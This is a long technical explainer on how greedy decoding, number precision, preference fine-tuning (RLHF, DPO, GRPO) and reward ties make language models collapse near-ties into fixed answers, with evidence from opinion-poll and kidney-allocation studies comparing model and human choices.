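Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers used arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, these routines increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

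The 992 to 8 split shows how often the conditions on the server put one token ahead of the other, not the model's choice probabilities. Two almost equally likely tokens could produce a very different split under other conditions. If a model gives two different answers at temperature zero, there is probably a near-tie somewhere in the text, but an experimenter has to read the probabilities or sample at a higher temperature to find out how close it is.

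The number format also matters. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and is much more precise. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. When a small reasoning model worked through a set of maths problems, its text differed between combinations on more than 90 per cent of the problems in BF16 and 2.2 per cent in FP32.

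One of their examples shows how far rounding can move a near-tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. If we count only these two words, a 53 to 47 split became an almost exact tie. The lead changed by about six points, which is more than the whole lead in a 52 to 48 split.

The BF16 format can explain a jump of this size. Between 16 and 32, the numbers it can represent are 0.125 apart. Two scores in that range are either equal, which gives an even split, or at least 0.125 apart, which gives a split of 53 to 47 or wider. A 52 to 48 split requires a difference of 0.08, which rounding would turn into an exact tie or a slightly larger lean. The decoder resolves an exact tie by a fixed rule unrelated to either option's merits, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

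Exact ties are common where greedy outputs diverge. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, the two formats produced different greedy outputs on 49 to 100 per cent of prompts. TinyLlama, the smallest model, gave different outputs on 59 of 100 maths problems. In 30 of those 59 cases, the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 at the point where the outputs diverged.

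Du and colleagues show that a rival token overtakes the leader exactly when rounding changes the difference between their scores by more than the original gap. For TinyLlama, they estimate a typical change of about 0.037. A 51 to 49 lean has a gap of 0.040, so a typical rounding error could nearly reverse it, while a 52 to 48 lean has a gap twice as large. Lowering the temperature does not make the two formats agree, because dividing all the scores by the same number keeps them in the same order.

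A flip can happen in only one place in a one-word answer, but in many places in a longer text. Only four of TinyLlama's 59 pairs of outputs differed at the first token. At comparable sizes, models trained to reason produced identical outputs 10 to 15 percentage points less often than models trained to follow instructions. Du and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of close decisions in long reasoning.

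Outputs can differ in wording and still give the same answer. TinyLlama's outputs matched token for token on 41 per cent of the maths problems, and gave the same final number on 58 per cent. When a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote programs, only 26 per cent of them matched, but on nearly 98 per cent of the tasks the two versions either both worked or both failed. Questions about careers have no correct answer for different lines of reasoning to converge on, so a small change early in the text may be more likely to change the final choice. Yuan and colleagues advise researchers to sample several times and report averages, or to use FP32 if they want a single greedy run.

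### Which models still let users set the temperature

Developers can no longer choose greedy decoding on many recent commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 among the models that return an error if a developer changes the temperature from its default. Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can also return this error. The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other temperatures. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, software that passes developers' requests to models from many companies.

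Some services accept a temperature setting and ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every request, but OpenAI's reasoning models still sampled at their internal default. No error message appeared because the requests went through an intermediary, OpenRouter. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model either. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes models that do not accept a temperature of zero in its temperature-zero results and marks them with an asterisk. Results labeled "temperature zero" may therefore come from ordinary sampling.

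If one of these models gives the same answer a hundred times, the provider may be truncating the probabilities or using a low default temperature, or the model may already assign nearly all the probability to one answer. The user cannot have caused the repetition by choosing greedy decoding. Anyone who runs an open model themselves can still choose it.

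## Fine-tuning on options that raters or rewards barely separate

Fine-tuning, unlike greedy decoding, can remove a near-tie from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a pretrained model is equally likely to recommend music and law, and developers then fine-tune it on the judgements of raters who favour music by 52 to 48. Depending on one setting, the tuned model could recommend music 69 per cent of the time or 99.97 per cent of the time. A near-tie can also disappear, for a different reason, when the two answers earn exactly the same reward.

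### From raters' votes to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score called a reward. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the share p of raters who prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

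Rearranging this gives r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p)), so an even split means equal rewards, a 52 to 48 split means a reward difference of 0.08, and an 80 to 20 split means a difference of 1.39.

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. To stop it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. With only two answers, let s be the reference model's probability of A and q the tuned model's. Training maximises

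q r_A + (1 − q) r_B − β [q log(q / s) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − s))].

The slope of this expression is zero when

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(s / (1 − s)) + (r_A − r_B) / β.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combine this optimum with the Bradley–Terry formula. The tuned model's odds are then

q / (1 − q) = s / (1 − s) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

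The formula sharpens the raters' preferences by raising their odds to the power 1/β. According to Slocum and colleagues, β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. In their example, 80 per cent of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to one, and the tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time.

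With the same reference model, a 52 to 48 split among raters gives music a share of 69 per cent at β = 0.1 and 99.97 per cent at β = 0.01. Decoding at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01 produced the same shares, because β acts on the raters' split as a temperature would. After tuning, however, the sharpening is in the model rather than the decoder, so a researcher who reads the model's probabilities will find 69 or 99.97 per cent.

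The formula does not amplify any preference the reference model already has. The table shows music's share after tuning on a 52 to 48 split among raters, for a reference model that splits evenly between music and law and for one that favours law.

| β | Reference gives music 50% | Reference gives music 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 31.7% |
| 0.1 | 69.0% | 48.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% | 99.92% |

At β = 0.01, a four-point lead among raters overrides a forty-point lead for law in the reference model.

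These figures hold if the Bradley–Terry model is right, the rewards fit the raters' split exactly and training reaches the optimum. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, has the same optimum. Training may stop before reaching it, which would leave more of the near-tie intact.

Errors in the rewards can also make the tuned model favour one option when raters have no preference. Suppose raters split evenly, but the reward model mistakenly scores music 0.05 higher. At β = 0.01, the tuned model would recommend music 99.3 per cent of the time. Such small errors are hard to avoid. If only one rater compares a pair of answers, the recorded split is 100 to 0, and the reward model must estimate the true split from similar pairs.

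Slocum and colleagues apply the result to the choice between two synonyms. A person who doesn't care which word they use will pick each about half the time. Unless the split is exactly even, the optimal tuned model may almost always use one of them.

### A preferential gap on a single scale

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single reward, so it cannot represent a preferential gap. Suppose raters compare three suggestions: a legal career (A), the same career with better pay (A+) and a career in music (B). Ninety-nine per cent prefer A+ to A, but they split evenly between B and each legal career. To fit all three results, the model would have to give A, A+ and B equal rewards while also making the reward for A+ 4.6 higher than the reward for A.

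No set of rewards fits all the raters' choices exactly. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards put music halfway between the two legal careers, 0.74 below A+ and 0.74 above A. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three suggestions equal probability, the optimal tuned model picks A+ over music 99.94 per cent of the time, and music over A just as often. The raters had no settled preference between music and either legal career, but the tuned model ranks A+ strictly above music and music strictly above A.

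This happens only if the reward model scores a suggestion the same way whatever the alternative is. When the prompt names two options, the reward can depend on the pair, and an even split can stay even.

A single reward scale also removes cycles. Slocum and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit intransitive preferences. If raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A by 52 to 48 each time, and compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are equal. The optimal tuned model then keeps the reference model's probabilities, whereas greedy decoding of the pairwise splits would always choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

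### Raters' liking for familiar text

Raters who see no difference in merit between two answers may still prefer the one that sounds more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychology research that found people tend to like things they have seen often and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better.

They measure familiarity by the probability that a pretrained model gives to an answer y, and write the reward as

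r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε,

where r_true is the answer's real merit, π_ref is the pretrained model's probability, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. If developers use the same pretrained model as the reference, the optimal tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When two answers have equal merit, only the first factor makes their probabilities differ. Without the bias, γ is 1 and their split stays the same as in the reference model. The bias raises γ above 1, which sharpens the split as a temperature of 1/γ would.

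Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness score, and tested whether the more probable answer got a higher helpfulness score. It tended to, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two pretrained models supplied the probabilities. Both estimates were clearly above zero. But equally correct answers may still differ in clarity or completeness, so some of this effect could reflect real differences in quality.

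If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7, and a 52 to 48 split in the reference model becomes 63 to 37. At β = 0.01, it becomes 99 to 1. These figures apply only to one-word answers, because the estimate of α is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 100-token answers, the same estimate would make γ only 1.06 at β = 0.1, which would barely change a near-tie.

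Zhang and colleagues also found that users can recover some of the lost variety by changing the prompt. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, a user asks for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompts and recovered 66.8 per cent of the model's diversity before fine-tuning. Direct prompts for the name of a US state mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities the model gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large body of training text.

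Much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers per question, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers with the plain request and 77.6 per cent with Verbalized Sampling. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent. When two careers are nearly tied, a model can easily list both, so the useful part would be the probabilities it states. But a model that gives music a probability of 52 per cent may still recommend it every time someone asks for one career.

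### When two answers earn the same reward

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks that a program can check, such as maths and coding problems. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Many of these problems have several acceptable answers, which all earn the same reward.

With a KL penalty, equal rewards leave the reference model's ratio unchanged at the optimum, whether it was 52 to 48 or 90 to 10, because the term (r_A − r_B)/β is zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the optimum is unique and gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but when rewards differ, this is true only in the narrow sense that none of these answers falls to zero probability. In the 80 to 20 example,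 the minority's answer keeps a probability of only 0.0001 per cent.

But developers may leave the penalty out. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, and Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, both set its coefficient to zero in their experiments. Training then maximises only the total probability of acceptable answers. If "music" and "law" are both acceptable, the total is 1 whether a model gives them 0.5 each, gives them 0.52 and 0.48, or always outputs "music". Lochab and colleagues prove that any division of probability among acceptable answers is optimal, provided that unacceptable answers get none.

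Maximising the reward does not by itself force a model to choose between equally good answers. Ma and colleagues state the opposite in their proposition on mode collapse, which is that, without a term that rewards randomness, every optimal model gives all its probability to a single answer. The even split between music and law is a counterexample. Their detailed proof shows that every distribution over correct answers achieves the same best value. They then consider only the extreme points of this set, which are the models that always give one answer, so they establish only that some optimal models are deterministic.

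### How a small lead grows

Training still tends to concentrate probability because of how it reaches an optimum. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question, then makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If music and law are both acceptable, each appearance of either gets the same boost, but the likelier answer appears more often and so gets more boosts in total.

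Lochab and colleagues express this as a theorem. If A is more likely than B and both are correct, the expected change in log(p_A / p_B) from one update is

η × A⁺ × K × (p_A − p_B),

where η is the size of the training step, K is the number of sampled answers and A⁺ is the boost for a correct answer. The change is positive, so A's lead tends to grow, and it grows faster as the gap widens. The theorem assumes that there is no KL penalty and that each answer has its own adjustable score, so that raising one score does not directly affect another. It also needs A⁺ to be positive, which requires at least one incorrect answer in the group. If all the sampled answers are correct, none is above the average and nothing changes.

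Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar equation for an idealised version of training, in which the model follows the exact average update in infinitely small steps:

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B.

Here a is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the model's current average reward. If acceptable answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the average reward is P, the total probability of an acceptable answer. A and B are both acceptable, so each has an advantage of 1 − P, and the right-hand side becomes (1 − P)(p_A − p_B).

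Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable under this kind of training, even with a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness, but their own equation does not support so strong a claim. When every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. An exact tie also stays a tie, although any disturbance would break it. A KL penalty adds a term that the equation leaves out, which changes the optimum to one that keeps the reference model's ratio.

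D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) make this argument more carefully in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They assume that one acceptable answer starts strictly ahead of all the others, that each answer has its own score, and that training follows the exact average update. They leave out KL penalties, bonuses for randomness and limits on update size. Under these conditions, the model eventually gives that answer every time. They add that the reward itself does not favour this outcome.

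A near-tie can take a long time to turn into a large lead. The lead grows only while the model still makes mistakes, so its final size depends on how many mistakes training removes. Suppose that music and law are the only acceptable answers, and that the remaining probability is spread thinly over very many unacceptable ones. If o is the odds of music over law, the idealised equation then implies that o − 1/o grows in proportion to the odds that an answer is acceptable. The table shows this growth for a model that starts with 90 per cent of its answers acceptable, split 52 to 48 between music and law.

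| Share of answers that are acceptable | Music's share of acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 52.0% |
| 99% | 68.9% |
| 99.9% | 94.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.4% |

The lead grows more slowly if all the mistakes are the same wrong answer. In that case, music's share is only about 54 per cent when 99 per cent of answers are acceptable.

Real training uses small random samples, so the answer that starts slightly ahead may not win. If music leads law 52 to 48, law still outnumbers music in 34 per cent of samples of 16 acceptable answers, and the next update then favours law. Lochab and colleagues tested exact ties in a small artificial task with three correct answers. When all the probabilities started equal, GRPO amplified whichever correct answer appeared more often, and the model collapsed onto an arbitrary one. Two training runs that start from the same near-tie could therefore settle on different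 answers.

Once an answer becomes rare, it is unlikely to recover, because training cannot reinforce an answer that the model never samples. An answer with a probability of 0.1 per cent appears in 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 samples.

### How much models collapse in practice

To measure the effect, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems with many correct answers, such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it is, so a change of wording doesn't count as a new solution. Their main measure of diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions, which is 0.50 when two solutions split 52 to 48 and 0.0006 when they split 99.97 to 0.03.

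Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in Python in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, the number fell to as low as 22. Because they compared the same model before and after, this is good evidence that the training caused the loss.

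Seven commercial models also gave highly repetitive answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 128 harder graph problems eight times. All 1,024 answers were correct, but they included an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Across the first three levels of difficulty, the commercial models answered 99 per cent of questions correctly, with a diversity of 0.23. The most diverse of the small open models had a diversity of 0.57 but answered only 27 per cent correctly. Nobody outside the companies can compare the commercial models with their earlier versions, so these results do not show which stage of training caused the repetition.

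Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tracked a different measure, the model's average confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to its own output. It rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The model's output distribution did sharpen, though their theorem about single answers, which was meant to explain this, may be wrong.

Which option fine-tuning favors may depend little on quality. In a grid task designed by Sinha and colleagues, two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. A policy trained with GRPO ended up at the first almost every time, even with a bonus for randomness. If the same holds for language, an answer reachable by many lines of reasoning could displace an equally good one reachable by only a few.

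### Training methods that keep more than one answer

Slocum and colleagues propose a change to the KL penalty, which they call Soft Preference Learning. The ordinary penalty does two jobs with one coefficient: it rewards randomness and it keeps the model close to the reference. Their method gives the first job its own coefficient, α, and leaves β to control the second. The optimal odds become

q / (1 − q) = (s / (1 − s))^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α).

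In ordinary training, α equals β. If the reference model gives both options equal probability and β = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces music's share from 69 to 60 per cent. At α = 1, the tuned model reproduces the raters' 52 to 48 split.

The tests of Soft Preference Learning used versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. On hard school maths problems with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning solved 10 per cent more problems than DPO and 4 per cent more than DPO with a higher temperature. On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model's probabilities a less accurate guide to whether its answers were right, while Soft Preference Learning with a large enough α made them a more accurate guide than before tuning.

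The method requires retraining, and it did worse than DPO on the easy and medium maths problems. The best results came from values of α well below 1, so the best-performing models still exaggerated the majority's lead. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some exaggeration helps because many disagreements between raters are noise. In one of the datasets they used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time. It is hard for a developer to remove noise from the ratings but keep real near-ties, because both look like an even split.

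Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. This cancels the advantage an answer gains by appearing more often. In their idealised model, the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards, so equally rewarded answers end up equally likely. DReST, a reward designed to train models to choose at random, is also smaller for choices that a model makes often.

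In practice, the method estimates the probability of each answer from how often it appears in the sampled group. Added to GRPO, it greatly increased the share of valid solutions that a small Gemma model found on three kinds of reasoning problem:

| Problem | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Working out causes and effects | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 32% | 90% |
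| Finding logical formulas | 10% | 61% |

With groups of only four answers, the method found 18 per cent of the causal solutions, hardly more than GRPO alone. It requires a way to tell when two texts give the same answer, and it doesn't work directly with methods that estimate rewards through a second model.

Inverse probability scaling would not preserve the split that a model learned from people. It moves both a 90 to 10 split and a 52 to 48 split between equally rewarded answers to 50 to 50. It may also remove preferences that an agent with a preferential gap should have. If A+ earns a reward of 1.02 and A earns 1.00, the model chooses A+ only 50.5 per cent of the time, rather than every time. Soft Preference Learning at α = 1 does better on this comparison because it keeps a 99 to 1 split among raters at 99 to 1.

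Other methods aim to divide probability evenly among correct answers. Lochab and colleagues add to GRPO a penalty for uneven probabilities. Across three models, this raised the share of maths problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, but the smallest model's accuracy on a single attempt fell by two points. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this method and several others on ModeBench, the gains were limited to particular kinds of problem.

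Their own method stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. With their smallest model, it raised the probability of two correct answers being different from 0.004 to 0.38. The share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 44 to 75 per cent, and the extra training time was small. The method can only preserve solutions the model has already found, so it would have to start before a near-tie disappears.

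### Raising the temperature afterwards

In theory, sampling at a high temperature can undo the sharpening for a one-word answer. If the reference model gave two answers equal probability and β was 0.1, the tuned odds are the raters' odds to the tenth power. A temperature of 10 cancels the exponent and returns a 69 to 31 split to 52 to 48.

However, a decoder applies the temperature to the whole vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 tokens besides the two careers each have a probability of one in a billion. At a temperature of 1, one of these tokens appears in about one answer in 10,000. At a temperature of 10, only about one answer in 7,000 is "music" or "law". A researcher with access to the probabilities can avoid this by restricting the choice to the two careers, but an ordinary user cannot.

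A high temperature affects every token, so longer answers are more likely to contain nonsense. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being nonsensical, 87 per cent of 200-token answers will contain at least one such token. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO model for short stories at a temperature of 1.4, some of the text turned into fragments of code and non-words. Their method avoids this because its parameter α acts like a temperature on whole texts. It makes less likely texts more likely without changing their ranking, whereas an ordinary per-token temperature can make an incoherent text more likely than a good one.

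D'Aliberti and colleagues found that the effect of temperature varied widely across commercial models. For GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts from 0.67 to 1.15, but reduced the share of correct answers from 62 to 56 per cent. For Grok 4.3, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 made no clear difference to the number of solutions. The same change reduced Kimi K3's accuracy from 97 to 21 per cent, and most of its answers reached the length limit.

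When equal rewards caused the sharpening, a user would not know what temperature to choose, because the size of the lead depends on how long training continued. In the idealised example that started at 52 to 48, a temperature of about 10 would restore the original split if training stopped when 99 per cent of answers were acceptable. If training stopped at 99.9 per cent, the temperature would need to be 36.

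## Survey questions and moral dilemmas on which people divide

Opinion polls and moral dilemmas can show how much of a human near-tie remains in a finished model, because researchers already know how people answered. Two papers from 2023 found that near-ties are often lost. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues gave models questions from American opinion polls, and some models tuned on human feedback put nearly all their probability on the most common answer. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models deliberately ambiguous moral scenarios, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most of the models were uncertain, but some gave firm answers.

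When people are divided on a question, a model that always gives the same answer may give the majority's or the minority's, and different models may give different answers. A model that always gives the answer chosen by 52 per cent of people exaggerates a real lead. It is harder to explain from the human split why a model would always give the minority answer, or why models would differ from each other, and these cases suggest that the choice is arbitrary.

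### How people choose between two kidney patients

The most detailed comparison of people and models is about who should receive a donated kidney when two patients need it. It draws on earlier experiments with people. In one of them, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people online to choose between pairs of fictional patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in each session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. One pair split people almost evenly:

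| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |
| Share of choices | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Individuals chose much more consistently than the group. On average, a person made their own more frequent choice 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 59 per cent expected over 20 repetitions if everyone had chosen at even odds. Most of the near-tie therefore came from people disagreeing with one another, though some people wavered. On pairs with an obvious answer, people repeated their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test slight improvements to either patient's case, so the results can't show whether the people who wavered had preferential gaps.

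Some people would rather not choose. In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 62 people each answered 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney, with the option of flipping a coin. They took that option in 275 of 930 answers, about 30 per cent. Another 60 people, without that option, had to pick a patient.

People who had to choose picked the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time. In the group that could flip a coin instead, 8 per cent of answers went to that patient. If the groups were otherwise alike, the people who flipped a coin would have chosen the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time if forced to choose. A wish to flip a coin is therefore not the same as a near-tie. McElfresh and colleagues likewise rejected the assumption that each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient.

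### The same choice put to language models

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models scenarios from these and other human experiments. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two DeepSeek models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since replaced most of them. The researchers used a temperature of 1, so greedy decoding cannot explain the results.

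In the first experiment, the patients in each of 14 pairs differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model went through the pairs 60 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3 per cent of their answers. The models went against their own usual choice much less often, from 0.2 per cent for Llama to 6.2 per cent for Claude.

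This comparison is between many different people and repeated runs of one model. A single person would also repeat most of their choices, so the models' consistency is less strange than it looks. But a model that learned how a population's answers divide should reproduce that division when sampled at a temperature of 1, and these models did not.

The researchers then gave the models the option to flip a coin, which the models rarely used. Claude used it most often, but still far less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with a statement such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall, though it affected some models.

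When each question came in a new conversation, some models chose to flip a coin slightly more often, but their choices were rigid. Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped a coin every time on two pairs in which the patients differed only in how much they drank. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama each did this on one pair. On the behavioural definition, a model that always chooses the coin flip prefers it to choosing either patient.

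Another experiment ranked eight types of patient, who were young or old, drank rarely or frequently, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. 289 people compared every pair, and each model did so 30 times. People generally favoured the young but weighed age against the other attributes, and could choose an older patient when the younger one drank frequently and had had cancer. Four models instead gave one attribute strict priority. Both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama always chose the patient who rarely drank over the one who drank frequently.

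### Which side the models take

When nearly everyone chose the same patient, the models did too. In several of the contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues, most models chose the patient that fewer people chose. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. In the pair that split people 52.9 to 47.1, this weighting would favour Patient B, the less popular choice.

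A priority that many models share may not be arbitrary, even if it puts them in the minority. They could have learned it from medical writing, for example, where expected benefit is a standard consideration. Disagreement among the models is harder to explain. The table shows how often seven of the models chose the first patient in two of the 14 pairs. Neither patient drinks in the first pair, and both are 32 in the second.

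| Model | Aged 32 with two dependents, over aged 18 with none | One dependent and one drink a day, over two dependents and two drinks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% |

These models disagree about which patient to favour, so some of them must disagree with most people. The two Gemini models, which come from the same company, agree on the first pair but not on the second. A user who asked only one model would see a firm moral view, but could get the opposite view from another.

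Some of the choices also depended on how the questions were presented. Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 pairs in a different order, in separate conversations, and with the patients' positions swapped. Shuffling the questions changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient in 43 per cent of pairs, and swapping the patients' positions changed Claude's in 36 per cent. None of these changes affected Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all the reversals occurred when the patients had different numbers of dependents, which was also where the models disagreed most with people.

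In the temperature tests, one pair of patients differed only in that one had one drink a day and the other had two. Five models always chose the lighter drinker at a temperature of 1, but the same five always chose the heavier drinker at temperatures of 0 and 2. Temperature alone cannot reverse a short answer in this way. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as the order of the patients, so these tests are poor evidence about the effect of temperature.

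### A newer model choosing between lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on choices closer to the one between law and music. They wrote 28 short life stories that covered a person's work, family, friendships and death, and varied details such as income and age at death. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs at a temperature of 1, answering either with a single token or after some reasoning.

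Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time. People who saw a pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 repeated its choice about 92 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 94 per cent when it reasoned first. It agreed with a randomly chosen person 66 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 68 per cent when it reasoned first, more often than another person did.

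The researchers explained these figures by assuming that people have a true preference for one life in each pair but sometimes answer at random. Under this assumption, people answered at random 30 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 9 per cent of the time without reasoning and 6 per cent with it. The researchers call these random answers noise, but under the behavioural definition some of them could reflect a lack of preference, which their assumption rules out.

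They estimate that GPT-5.4 followed the majority's true preference on 86 per cent of pairs without reasoning and 92 per cent with it. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the true rate could be 100 per cent. This suggests that GPT-5.4 usually exaggerates a lead that exists among people, but it reveals little about near-ties, because the fitted model splits people's true preferences more evenly than 60 to 40 on only about 15 per cent of pairs. If GPT-5.4 picked a side at random on those pairs and followed the majority on the rest, it would still match the majority's preference 93 per cent of the time.

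The order of the stories also affected GPT-5.4's choices. When the model answered directly, the effect was about five times as strong as in people and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, the effect was in the same direction as in people and less than twice as strong.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, when tested on 100 dilemmas, agreed with the majority human vote between 62 and 88 per cent of the time. This measure is limited because it counts a 52 to 48 vote the same as a unanimous one.

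### Base models and their tuned versions

The results so far come from fine-tuned models. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers have to compare a tuned model with its base model, which has only been pretrained.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 collections of human answers, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion polls, and tested how well 45 models predicted the split in each group. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than giving every option equal probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

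Fine-tuning raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-72B from 13.3 to 27.6. Across models, it improved predictions when most people agreed but made them worse when people were divided. According to Hu and colleagues, this happens because tuned models follow the instructions better but also spread their predictions over fewer answers.

The researchers read the base models' token probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages, because this gave better predictions. As with Verbalized Sampling, these percentages may not match how often a model chooses each option, so the benchmark probably understates how much fine-tuning sharpens actual choices.

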